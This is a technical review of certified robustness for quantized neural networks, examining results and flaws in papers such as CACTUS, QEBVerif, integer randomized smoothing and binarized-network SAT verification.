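Xu and Singh don't say whether their experiments quantized activations as well as weights. They report only that they quantized the networks to fp16 and int8. They describe quantization in general as reducing the precision of weights and activations, but their rounding formula, theorem and training objective all deal with weights.

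The choice of αβ-CROWN as the verifier suggests that only the weights were rounded. A network with int8 weights converted back to real numbers is still an ordinary ReLU network, so αβ-CROWN can process it. Rounded activations are step functions, which need their own bounds, and the paper doesn't mention extending the verifier to handle them.

If activations weren't rounded in the CACTUS evaluation, the certificates apply to a real-valued network whose weights lie on an int8 grid, not to the integer program, which also rounds and clamps after every layer. The comparison with QA-IBP would be uneven too, because QA-IBP handles activation rounding and the comparison wouldn't take that into account. If activations were rounded, the CACTUS results are more impressive, because training only perturbed the weights, but then it's unclear how αβ-CROWN obtained sound bounds.

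### The collapse of SABR

Converting a SABR-trained MNIST network to fp16 cut its certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 98.22% to 81.12% and raised its error rate on clean digits from 0.77% to 3.86%. These changes are surprisingly large, given that fp16 keeps 11 significant bits. Rounding to that precision changes a weight by at most about 0.05%, except for extremely small weights, where the absolute error is negligible.

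Murray reports that a search near the decision boundaries of three certifiably trained networks found false certificates in fp16 at Euclidean radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009. The standard radii for those networks are 0.14 to 0.3. The CACTUS experiments used different networks and a different norm, so this isn't a direct test. But if fp16 rounding errors are that small, they should overturn few certificates on ordinary test images.

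If the verifier did its own calculations in fp16, accumulated rounding could make it certify fewer inputs, but that wouldn't affect clean accuracy. A mistake in converting the batch normalization could affect both. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether either happened.

The larger networks make the collapse look even less like a general effect of quantization:

| Network and test | SABR, clean / certified | CACTUS, clean / certified |
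|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fp16 | 62.45 / 45.32 | 65.78 / 48.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 at 2/255, int8 | 58.67 / 41.23 | 62.34 / 44.78 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet at 4/255, unquantized | 32.45 / 18.67 | 31.78 / 18.23 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet at 4/255, int8 | 29.34 / 16.45 | 30.78 / 17.34 |

On ResNet-18, SABR kept 41.23% certified accuracy in int8, more than twice its 17.86% on CNN7. Xu and Singh used a weaker, incomplete verifier for ResNet-18, which should have lowered the ResNet-18 figure. CACTUS's advantage over SABR in int8 shrinks from 40 points on CNN7 to 3.6 on ResNet-18, and to 0.9 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

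The TinyImageNet baseline is also odd. Müller and colleagues reached 20.46% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255. The baseline's 18.67% at four times that radius would be a remarkable result on its own, but Xu and Singh don't comment on it.

Several numbers recur where they shouldn't. The unquantized SABR results match the published ones to within 0.03 points in all four settings, although Xu and Singh describe every result as an average of three of their own runs. They may have copied the published figures or evaluated the released networks. If they copied the figures and trained new networks to quantize, the 98.22% before quantization and the 81.12% after it come from different networks. The same pair of results, 32.45% and 18.67%, appears for SABR on TinyImageNet and for SABR on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights pruned. Four of the six certified gains at high pruning levels are exactly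 2.78 points. In one appendix table, the uncompressed SABR network has the same accuracies as the SABR network with 50% pruning in the main table.

These problems make the exact size of CACTUS's advantage unreliable, though some may be clerical errors and they don't show that the method fails. The preprint is marked "Under review" and links to no code. No revised version, public review or independent replication appears to exist.

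### Other measurements after quantization

Nobody else seems to have measured how many worst-case certificates a SABR network loses in int8. Related work mostly measures how often quantization changes a prediction, and the results vary a lot. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking compiled networks by querying them, simulated int8 with rounded weights and activations, and only 2 of 400 clean predictions changed. In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024), an int8 ResNet18 chose the same class as the original on 85.80% of inputs, and a ready-made int8 MNIST network did so on only 54.69%. Nagel and colleagues lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy when they quantized a ResNet18 to 8 bits, so the conversion procedure probably matters more than the number of bits. A poor conversion might also explain the SABR result.

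ProCerDCL also tested real int8 programs built with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks, and reached a conclusive result on 199 of 200 inputs. Its certificates are probabilistic and apply to randomly sampled changes to the image. An attacker could still change the prediction on 55.3% of inputs in one setting and 65.3% in the other, so these results aren't a substitute for certified accuracy. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) also certifies fp16 and int8 versions of a network with a stated probability, and saves time by reusing the original network's certification.

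The fp16 result would be easy to check. Müller and colleagues released their trained networks, so one could round the weights to fp16 and verify the networks again to see whether the certificates disappear. Verifying one network on the full CIFAR-10 test set took them about 28 hours on a single GPU.

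## Training against every quantization up to a given coarseness

CACTUS uses gradient ascent to find one bad weight change and may miss a worse one. Dang and colleagues instead bound how far any quantized version of a network can depart from the original on the images of a finite dataset, provided that rounding moves no input, weight or activation by more than a set amount. They also train networks to keep this bound small.

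Let δ be the set amount. The largest rounding error in a format with step q is q/2 if it rounds to the nearest value, and almost q if it rounds down. One bound therefore covers every format whose rounding errors are at most δ, whatever its bit width or its rule for ties. The bound also covers the small deviations in rounding that Google warns of on mobile hardware, if δ is large enough to include them.

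Saturation is an exception. Clamping can move a number by much more than δ, so the format's range has to be wide enough for every activation that occurs.

### Why the problem is bilinear

For a single image, the original network's scores are known, and only the quantized version is uncertain. Each neuron in the quantized network computes Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b. In ordinary robustness verification, the weights wⱼ are fixed, so this sum is linear in the activations xⱼ. Here the weights are also unknown, so each term is a product of two unknowns. The problem is therefore bilinear, meaning that each product is linear in either factor when the other is fixed.

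The product surface is a saddle, which makes exact optimization hard. If w and x both range from −1 to 1, then wx + 0.1w is 1.1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0.9 at the corner (−1, −1). A search that only moves uphill can stop at (−1, −1) and miss the maximum at (1, 1).

Dang and colleagues rewrite the worst-case difference as a bilinear optimization problem and solve it for provable bounds. The standard way to relax such a problem is the McCormick envelope, which replaces each product with four linear inequalities. Let w⁻ and x⁻ be the lowest values of w and x. Then w − w⁻ and x − x⁻ are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

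wx ≥ w⁻x + x⁻w − w⁻x⁻

The other three inequalities come from the other corners in the same way. Every true product satisfies all four, so a linear program built on them gives a sound bound. The envelope differs from the true product by at most a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. If a weight and an activation can each move by 0.01 in either direction, the error is at most 0.0001, but activation intervals widen in later layers and the error grows with them.

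Solving a separate optimization problem for every image at every training step would take too long, so Dang and colleagues train with a faster scheme based on interval bound propagation.

### Multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain activation

The neuron from the first section has weights 0.5 and −0.3, inputs 2.0 and 1.35, and a bias of 0.05. If δ is 0.01, the first weight lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and its input between 1.99 and 2.01. The extremes of a product of two intervals always occur at their endpoints, so it is enough to multiply the endpoints in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results.

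| Quantity | Original | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight times first input | 1.0000 | 0.9751 | 1.0251 |
| Second weight times second input | −0.4050 | −0.4216 | −0.3886 |
| Bias | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0600 |
| Sum, after ReLU | 0.6450 | 0.5935 | 0.6965 |
| Output, after rounding | 0.6450 | 0.5835 | 0.7065 |

No quantized version within δ can move this neuron's output by more than 0.0615.

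Trying four corners for every weight is awkward on a GPU. A slightly looser version keeps the midpoints μⱼ and radii rⱼ of ordinary IBP. The new midpoint is the usual weighted sum, and the new radius is

r′ = Σⱼ |wⱼ| rⱼ + δ Σⱼ (|μⱼ| + rⱼ) + 2δ

The first term is the same as in IBP with fixed weights. The second accounts for the uncertain weights, and 2δ covers the bias and the rounding of the output. In the example, the three terms are 0.008, 0.0337 and 0.02, which add up to 0.0617, almost the same as the exact answer.

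The second term grows with the number of inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of 0.5 each, it is about 5, but the error can only get that large if all 1,000 weight errors have the same sign. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, their combined effect would typically be about 0.09. A worst-case bound on an ordinary network can therefore be far above the error that any real format produces, which is a good reason to train for tighter bounds.

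Computing the classification loss on the worst-case scores, as in full-precision IBP training, gives an upper bound on the loss of every quantized version in the family. The bounds contain no rounding operation, so this loss has useful gradients without a straight-through estimator. Training can lower the loss by shrinking weights, as in QA-IBP, and also activations, because the second term of the radius adds up their sizes.

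### Guaranteed accuracy, and what it depends on

If the bounds guarantee that the correct class has the highest score, every quantized version within δ classifies that image correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of images for which this holds. It may understate a real device's accuracy, because it is calculated using the worst quantization for each image separately, whereas a device uses the same rounded weights for all images.

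Dang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They obtained non-trivial guaranteed accuracy on several architectures and report that robust training significantly improved robustness to quantization.

As with the weight budget in CACTUS, how coarse a quantization a fixed δ represents depends on the size of the weights. If the example neuron's weights and bias are multiplied by ten, its output rises to 6.45. With δ still at 0.01, the radius is 0.134, or 2% of the output instead of almost 10%. The int8 rounding errors would also be ten times larger, so the smaller percentage doesn't mean the network is more robust. Translating a guaranteed accuracy at a fixed δ into a number of bits requires knowing the ranges of the weights and activations.

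Using one δ for everything also wastes some of the guarantee on errors that rounding cannot produce. In the MNIST network of Lechner and colleagues, weights are multiples of 1/64 and activations are multiples of 1/32. Rounding a weight to the nearest value moves it by at most 1/128, while rounding an activation down can move it by almost 1/32. A single limit large enough for the activations is therefore four times as large as the weights require.

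The guarantee covers the effect of rounding at the given images, but not adversarial attacks. An image that every quantized version of the network classifies correctly may still have an adversarial example close by. The bound allows the input to move by δ, but rounding can take up all of that, leaving no room for an adversarial perturbation.

One remedy would be to widen only the first interval, from δ to ε + δ, where ε is the attack radius. The same propagation would then cover every allowed image and every quantized version together, but the bounds would be looser. Two of the method's inventors, Wicker and Patane, had already worked on a similar combination with colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) covers adversarial changes to the input of networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.

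### Joining a rounding bound to a robustness certificate

Another remedy keeps the two proofs separate. Suppose that a verifier has shown that the full-precision network's margin is at least m throughout a region of allowed images. Suppose also that quantization moves no score by more than d anywhere in that region. In the worst case, the correct class loses d and its closest rival gains d, so

quantized margin ≥ m − 2d

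The certificate carries over to the quantized network whenever d is below m/2, which is 0.6 for m = 1.2. With d = 0.4, the quantized margin is at least 0.4, so the certificate still holds. With d = 0.7, the lower bound on the margin is −0.2, which is inconclusive.

This approach lets engineers reuse the mature verifiers for real-valued networks. Both bounds must hold over the same region. Bounding the rounding error only at the data points is not enough, because an attacker can choose an image where the error is larger. The integer scores must also first be multiplied by their scale, so that d is in the units of the full-precision scores.

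The factor of 2 often makes the bound looser than necessary. In the two-pixel network of the earlier sections, class A scores 2h + 5 and class B scores h + 30. At radius 4, the real-valued margin is at least 17.5. The integer network rounds h down by at most 0.75, so A's score falls by at most 1.5, and m − 2d gives 14.5. But both scores use the same h, so the margin is h − 25 and can fall by only 0.75. Bounding the change in the margin directly gives 16.75, which is close to the true minimum of 17.

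Conversely, if the quantized network's margin on an input is above 2d, the full-precision network must choose the same class. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) build a run-time check on a related idea. They use verification to bound the highest confidence an input can have if the two networks disagree on it. A correction system then detects possible disagreements while the network runs and eliminates them. If the corrected system always gives the full-precision answer, a full-precision robustness certificate holds for it without any further subtraction.

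### Bounding the error over a region

*On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) gives the simplest bound on d, a formula that multiplies each layer's rounding error by the sizes of all the other layers and adds up the results. A layer's size is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. If a network has five layers of size 4, and the rounding errors entering each neuron add up to at most 0.1, then the bound for inputs no larger than 1, ignoring biases, is 5 × 4⁴ × 0.1 = 128, which would far exceed most margins.

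Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, follow the two networks through the layers side by side. Write w and x for an original weight and activation, and ŵ and x̂ for the quantized ones. Their products differ by

ŵx̂ − wx = ŵ(x̂ − x) + (ŵ − w)x

Each input contributes two errors to a neuron, the error arriving from the previous layer and the new error from rounding the weight. Adding these over all inputs, with the bias error and half a step for rounding the output, gives an interval for the neuron's error. The method then works out how ReLU in the original network and clamping in the quantized one can change that interval.

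In one of the paper's examples, a neuron has weights 1.2 and −0.2, which round to 1.25 and −0.25. Over the input region, the original neuron's output lies between 0.36 and 0.92, and the quantized neuron's between 0.25 and 1. Subtracting these intervals bounds the error between −0.67 and 0.64. Tracking the difference directly bounds it between −0.194 and 0.133, a quarter of the width. Most of the remaining width comes from the half-step allowance for rounding.

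The method bounds this small network's output error between −0.245 and 0.118. The region contains only 49 integer inputs, and running both networks on all of them gives errors from −0.152 to 0.002. Even with two hidden neurons, the bound is more than twice as wide as the actual range of errors.

A slower variant replaces the intervals with linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues compared the three approaches on MNIST networks at a radius of 3 pixel levels. The table shows the average width of the error interval for the predicted class at 8 bits, and how many of 150 tasks the linear variant proved, which combined 30 images with five error limits from 1 to 8.

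| Hidden layers | Separate intervals | Difference intervals | Differences with linear bounds | Tasks proved by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 27 |

Increasing a network's depth hurts more than increasing its width. If the other classes had the same error interval as the predicted one, quantization could lower the margin by the full interval width in the table. At 8 bits, the largest network would then need a full-precision margin above 6.2 throughout the region, although its clean accuracy matches the original's 98%. At 4 bits, it would need a margin of about 50.

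These experiments bound only the predicted class's score, so they do not give the d used in the m − 2d argument. A user would have to repeat the analysis for every class or apply it to the differences between scores. When the intervals are inconclusive, QEBVerif passes both networks to an integer-programming solver, which makes the method complete but slower. Finding the exact worst-case error is NP-hard even for two layers and a fixed rounding of the weights.

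Linear bounds can also be much wider than separate intervals at low precision. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the linear variant's average width at 4 bits and radius 3 was 145.7, compared with 0.70 for separate intervals. At 8 bits, the linear variant's width was only 0.01. Much of this widening at low precision probably comes from the half-step allowance at every neuron, which is four times larger at 6 bits than at 8.

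*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* narrows the bounds for small regions. It describes each neuron as a center plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The constrained version also removes values that a neuron cannot produce, such as outputs above its clamp, and finds the final bounds by linear programming. The table gives average widths and times over ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits:

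| Radius, in steps of 1/256 | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif's linear variant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6 | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13 | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19 | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 26 | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

Zonotopes without constraints took about 2 milliseconds, but their bounds were over 50% wider. All the experiments use regions around a single input point, so the averages may not hold for other kinds of regions.

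Even the smallest of these widths is large for ACAS Xu. The loosest limit that Zhang and colleagues tried to prove on these networks was an error of 0.4 in either direction, which allows a width of at most 0.8. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. The true quantization error should shrink as bits are added, so at that radius the bounds mainly reflect the size of the input region. The analysis propagates the two networks separately and loses much of what they have in common before the final subtraction. Sharing the unknowns for the input hardly changed the average width, which suggests that most of the loss happens in the hidden layers.

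### Stability after rounding

An equilibrium network applies one layer repeatedly until its state stops changing, and uses that final state as its output. Rounding its weights can reduce its accuracy, and can also prevent it from settling at all. Engineers use related networks as controllers because they come with stability guarantees. For example, a single neuron that repeats z = ReLU(0.9z + 0.1) settles at z = 1. If the format has steps of 1/8, the weight 0.9 becomes 0.875 and the neuron settles at 0.8. With steps of 1/4, the weight becomes 1, and z grows by 0.1 at every repetition without settling.

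Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, prove when this cannot happen. Let W be the matrix of repeated weights and c the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, where I is the identity matrix. For the single neuron, c is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the rounding error ΔW has a norm below c, the quantized network still has exactly one equilibrium, and the solver still converges to it with a suitable step size. The equilibrium moves by at most

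(‖ΔW‖ / c) · ‖quantized equilibrium‖

In the example with steps of 1/8, this is (0.025 / 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.2, which equals the distance from 1 to 0.8. The proof is short because rounding can lower c by at most the norm of ΔW.

The theorem was tested on an MNIST network with one layer of 100 neurons, for which c was 0.227. At 3 and 4 bits, the rounding error was 5.36 and 2.66 times c, and the solver failed to converge. At 5 bits, the error was 1.25 times c, but the solver still converged, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Quantization-aware training produced a 4-bit network with 96.78% accuracy whose c was still positive after rounding, at 0.006.

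At 8 bits, the norm of the rounding error was 0.035, which limits the relative movement of the equilibrium to 18%. Across 6 to 16 bits, the measured movement was 3 to 10 times smaller than the bound on all 2,560 test inputs. The norm has to be computed from the rounded weights, because the worst-case norm for a 100-by-100 matrix of 8-bit weights between −1 and 1 is 0.39, which would fail the test.

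Since the theorem holds for every input, it could supply a d for the m − 2d argument. This would require bounding the size of the equilibrium over the region and multiplying by the norm of the output layer. Rounded activations are harder to cover because they add an error at every solver iteration. The theory bounds the total error by the error per iteration divided by 1 − r, where r is the solver's contraction rate. For this network, that bound is about 130 times the error per iteration, even at the best step size. Li and colleagues quantized the weights and biases in their experiments but leave open whether the guarantees of equilibrium-based controllers still hold after quantization.

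Fixed-point hardware that wraps on overflow is a harder case. In 8-bit arithmetic, 127 + 1 becomes −128. This error far exceeds any reasonable δ, and wrapping does not preserve order, so QA-IBP's bounds would not be sound either. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) shrinks the whole hidden state after each layer whenever its energy, the average of its squared values, exceeds a limit or the previous layer's energy. On a small MNIST transformer, this cut activation overflow from over 11% to below 0.012%. Accuracy at 12 bits reached 86.55%, but stayed near chance when the model was trained without this shrinking step.

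The energy limit holds by construction, but it does not rule out overflow. An average energy of 1 over 100 values still allows one of them to be 10. The projection also acts after wrapping, when a value may already have the wrong sign, and shrinking the state does not correct the sign. The method proves that the hidden state stays bounded, but not that the network's answer is correct or robust. The experiments test an image classifier, not a controller.

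## Certificates from random noise and from binary networks

The methods so far all bound the values inside the network, layer by layer. Integer randomized smoothing (IntRS) instead runs an int8 network on many noisy copies of an image and derives a certified radius from how often it predicts each class. Another approach reduces every weight and activation to one bit, so that a logic solver can determine exactly whether the network is robust. The solver can do this in milliseconds, but only if the network was trained to make it possible.

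### Voting over noisy copies

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, introduced IntRS. It certifies the vote, not the network's answer on a single image. For CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

1. Add random noise to 100 copies of the image, run the network on each, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
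3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote, correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The noise has scale σ and follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, which has the usual bell shape but takes only values on the input grid. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

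A network trained only on clean images would classify noisy ones badly, so Lin and colleagues add noise of the same scale during quantization-aware training. They compute no bounds, so training takes about as much computation as usual. Sampling the noise for one batch of CIFAR-10 images took over three minutes, so they generated noise in advance and reshuffled it.

### From a vote share to a radius

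Suppose class A wins a share p of the votes and an attacker shifts the image by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the worst possible network assigns class A to every noisy image on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For ordinary Gaussian noise, this boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and A keeps more than half of the votes until the shifted image reaches it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.975, the radius is 0.25 × 1.96 = 0.49 in Euclidean distance.

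Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 99.993%, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. This limit is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

### An error in the integer theorem

The argument works only if the noise has the same distribution in every direction. This is true of ordinary Gaussian noise but not of discrete noise, which moves in whole grid steps along one pixel and in finer steps along a diagonal. The theorem of Lin and colleagues still uses the quantile of one-dimensional discrete noise for every direction, which can make the radius too large.

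With discrete noise on a grid of whole numbers and σ = 1, suppose a classifier adds up eight pixels and outputs B if the sum is at least 8 above the clean image's sum, and A otherwise. Class A then wins 99.62% of the votes on the clean image. One-dimensional discrete noise is at most 2 with probability 99.54% and at most 3 with probability 99.99%, so its 99.62% quantile is 3. By the theorem, no change shorter than 3 should alter the vote. But raising each of the eight pixels by 1, a change of length √8 ≈ 2.83, gives B 57% of the votes.

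The written proof also sets A's share after the shift equal to its share before, although the shift can lower it.

The formula in the algorithm instead uses the ordinary normal quantile and gives the correct radius, 2.67, in the example. On a grid of 8-bit pixel levels, the two formulas differ by at most about half a level, or 0.002, so the choice hardly affects the published accuracies. The error matters mainly for coarse grids or very small σ.

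A simple repair is to draw ordinary Gaussian noise and round it. The theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 for ordinary Gaussian noise still applies, because it holds for any classifier, including one that first rounds its input. The clean and attacked images both lie on the grid, so adding noise and then rounding gives the same result as adding rounded noise. The rounding error therefore needs no separate accounting, although Lin and colleagues reject this repair partly because they consider the error hard to account for. An integer-only device can draw rounded noise from a table. The certificate also holds if the noisy pixels are clamped to the range 0 to 255, because clamping can count as part of the classifier too.

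At σ = 0.25, rounded and discrete noise are so similar that no class's share of the vote on a CIFAR-10 image can differ between them by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Yet for an int8 network at σ = 1, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35% at radius 0.25 with discrete noise, but only 19% with continuous noise followed by quantization. The kind of noise cannot explain this 16-point gap, which probably comes from another difference, such as how the noisy images were clipped or scaled.

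### Accuracy and running time

Lin and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Each cell gives the certified accuracy of the int8 version, then that of full-precision smoothing, in percent:

| Noise scale σ | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59 / 59 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.25 | 61 / 62 | 42 / 44 | 26 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
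| 0.50 | 52 / 54 | 39 / 43 | 29 / 32 | 22 / 22 | 8 / 9 |
| 1.00 | 35 / 39 | 28 / 33 | 23 / 28 | 18 / 22 | 12 / 15 |

Going from full precision to int8 loses at most five points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by one level produces a change of length √3072 / 255 = 0.217. The 61% at radius 0.25 therefore also covers every change of up to one level per value, for which Lechner and colleagues certified at most 34.1%.

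These percentages may be too high. Lin and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a fraction of the test set, but their formula divides by the number of images on which the method doesn't abstain. If it abstains on 25 of 100 images and certifies 35 correctly, the formula gives 47% instead of 35%. The formula can also reverse the ranking of two methods. A method with 50 correct certificates, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions scores 83%, while one with 70 correct, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions scores 78%. The tables do not list abstentions or state which denominator they use. If they use the formula's, the bottom row would be the most inflated, because abstentions become more common as σ grows.

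Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies took 55.8 seconds on a desktop processor, 3.5 times faster than the 194.4 seconds it took in floating point. Even at that speed, the full test set would take six and a half days. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took more than eight minutes per image.

Prediction without a radius needs fewer copies. At σ = 0.25, the int8 vote was correct on 73% of images with 100 copies and abstained on 15%. With 1,000 copies it was correct on 77% and abstained on 5%, and with 10,000 on 80% and 2%. (The published pseudocode accepts the leading class at a p-value of up to 0.5, which would almost never lead to abstention. This is presumably a misprint for 0.001.)

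An attacker can also make the classifier abstain, because the certificate rules out a wrong class but does not guarantee an answer. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may keep only slightly more than half of the vote. Distinguishing a 50.1% share from a tie with 99.9% confidence takes more than two million noisy copies of the input, so a real device would usually abstain.

### One-bit layers as counting rules

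In a binary network, activations are 0 or 1 and weights are −1 or 1, or 0 where training has removed a connection. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use the fact that a neuron's weighted sum is then the number of active inputs with weight 1 minus the number with weight −1.

Suppose a neuron has four inputs with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. Batch normalization turns their sum s into 0.8s + 0.5, and the neuron outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. That requires s ≥ −0.625, and since s is a whole number, s ≥ 0. For a bit x, −x equals (not x) − 1, so the condition becomes

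x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ + (not x₄) ≥ 2

The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these four statements are true. The batch-normalization constants affect only the threshold of 2, which engineers can compute once. After that, the hidden layers need no fractional arithmetic. Jia and Rinard give all classes the same scale in the last layer, so that comparing two scores also reduces to counting.

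As with the bit-vector formulas, a SAT solver then searches for an attack, and the image is robust if none exists. The solver tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and records a new rule whenever it reaches a contradiction. Standard solvers accept only "or" statements, and one common way to translate a counting rule into them adds variables in proportion to the number of inputs times the threshold. A neuron with 500 inputs and a threshold of 250 would need on the order of 125,000 extra variables.

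Jia and Rinard's solver, MiniSatCS, handles counting rules directly by keeping a running count of each neuron's true and false inputs. In the example, three false statements force the output to 0. If the output has to be 1 and two statements are false, the other two must be true. This method cut the mean solving time from 0.242 seconds to 0.005 on a large MNIST network trained for robustness.

Rounding the input makes the problem easier still. Jia and Rinard round pixels to multiples of 0.61 on MNIST and about 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10, both just over twice the largest radius. An attacked pixel can then cross at most one rounding boundary, so it adds at most one unknown bit. On MNIST, a black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to zero, so an attacker cannot use the black pixels that make up most of the image. The certificates are valid because the rounding is part of the classifier. But some of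 the robustness comes from the coarse input, and real-valued networks could round their inputs too.

### Training for the solver

Zero weights shorten the counting rules, but their location matters. The usual method drops every weight below a threshold. On a small MNIST network, this removed 81% of the weights overall but only 16% in the first convolutional layer. A convolution reuses its weights at every position in the image, so a dense first layer produces a long rule at each one. Jia and Rinard instead give every weight a separate trainable on-off mask, and weight decay gradually switches masks off. This removed 84% of the weights overall and 91% in the first layer.

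They also penalize thresholds above 5. If a neuron with 100 inputs outputs 1 when at most three of them are true, the solver knows the output is 0 once four inputs are true. If the threshold is 50, the solver may have to fix half of the inputs before it can determine the output.

The table shows how each change affected solving time and clean accuracy. Times are means over 40 test images with a limit of one hour each:

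| Network and change | Solving time before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST: masks | 756 s | 0.002 s | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Small, CIFAR-10: masks | 0.267 s | 0.003 s | 54.78% | 55.22% |
| Large, MNIST: threshold penalty | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 98.88% | 96.26% |
| Large, CIFAR-10: threshold penalty | 206 s | 0.009 s | 53.91% | 35.17% |

Masks barely reduced accuracy. The threshold penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 19 points, although accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 15.32% to 24.69%. Without the penalty, many images hit the time limit on the large networks, so the true speedups are larger than those in the table.

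Robustness itself comes from training on PGD attacks. These attacks need a gradient through the one-bit step, and the usual straight-through estimator made them too weak. The large CIFAR-10 network trained with that estimator withstood PGD at 8/255 on 22.79% of images, but the solver could prove robustness on only 11.13%. Jia and Rinard replaced the estimator's derivative with that of a smooth S-shaped curve and adjusted the curve's steepness in every pass to make the attack as strong as possible. This raised certified accuracy to 20.08%, with PGD accuracy almost unchanged at 24.69%. In the last ten passes, they also trained on attacks that the solver found where PGD had failed, which raised certified accuracy to 22.55%.

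### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and Rinard compare their networks with real-valued ones that have the same layers, using figures from earlier work by Xiao and colleagues. Times include building the formula:

| Test and network size | Binary: clean | Binary: certified | Binary: time per image | Real-valued: clean | Real-valued: certified | Real-valued: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
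| MNIST 0.1, small | 97.44% | 89.29% | 0.02 s | 98.68% | 94.33% | 5 s |
| MNIST 0.1, large | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.11 s | 98.95% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST 0.3, small | 94.31% | 66.42% | 0.01 s | 97.33% | 80.68% | 7 s |
| MNIST 0.3, large | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.12 s | 97.54% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, small | 46.58% | 26.13% | 0.03 s | 61.12% | 45.93% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, large | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.18 s | 61.41% | 41.4% | 366 s |
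| CIFAR-10 8/255, small | 37.75% | 18.93% | 0.03 s | 40.45% | 20.27% | 61 s |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, large | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.18 s | 42.81% | 19.8% | 422 s |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binary networks, though the hardware may have differed. The small binary network's certified accuracy is 14 points below the real-valued network's on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 20 points below on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so Jia and Rinard are generous in calling the accuracies comparable in most cases. The large binary networks lead at the bigger radii partly because the solver for the real-valued networks ran out of time on some images, including 24.1% of them on MNIST at 0.3.

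Verification of the binary networks did not time out on any image, so each certified accuracy is the network's exact robust accuracy rather than a lower bound. The large MNIST network withstood PGD at 0.3 on 87.90% of images, but verification showed that PGD missed an existing attack on about 10% of the test set.

The same solver can check more complicated properties. Jia and Rinard combined the two MNIST networks and rejected any image on which the networks disagreed. An attack then has to push both networks to the same wrong class. At radius 0.3, attacks could succeed on 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone, but clean accuracy fell to 93.32%.

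### Binary-network verification in 2026

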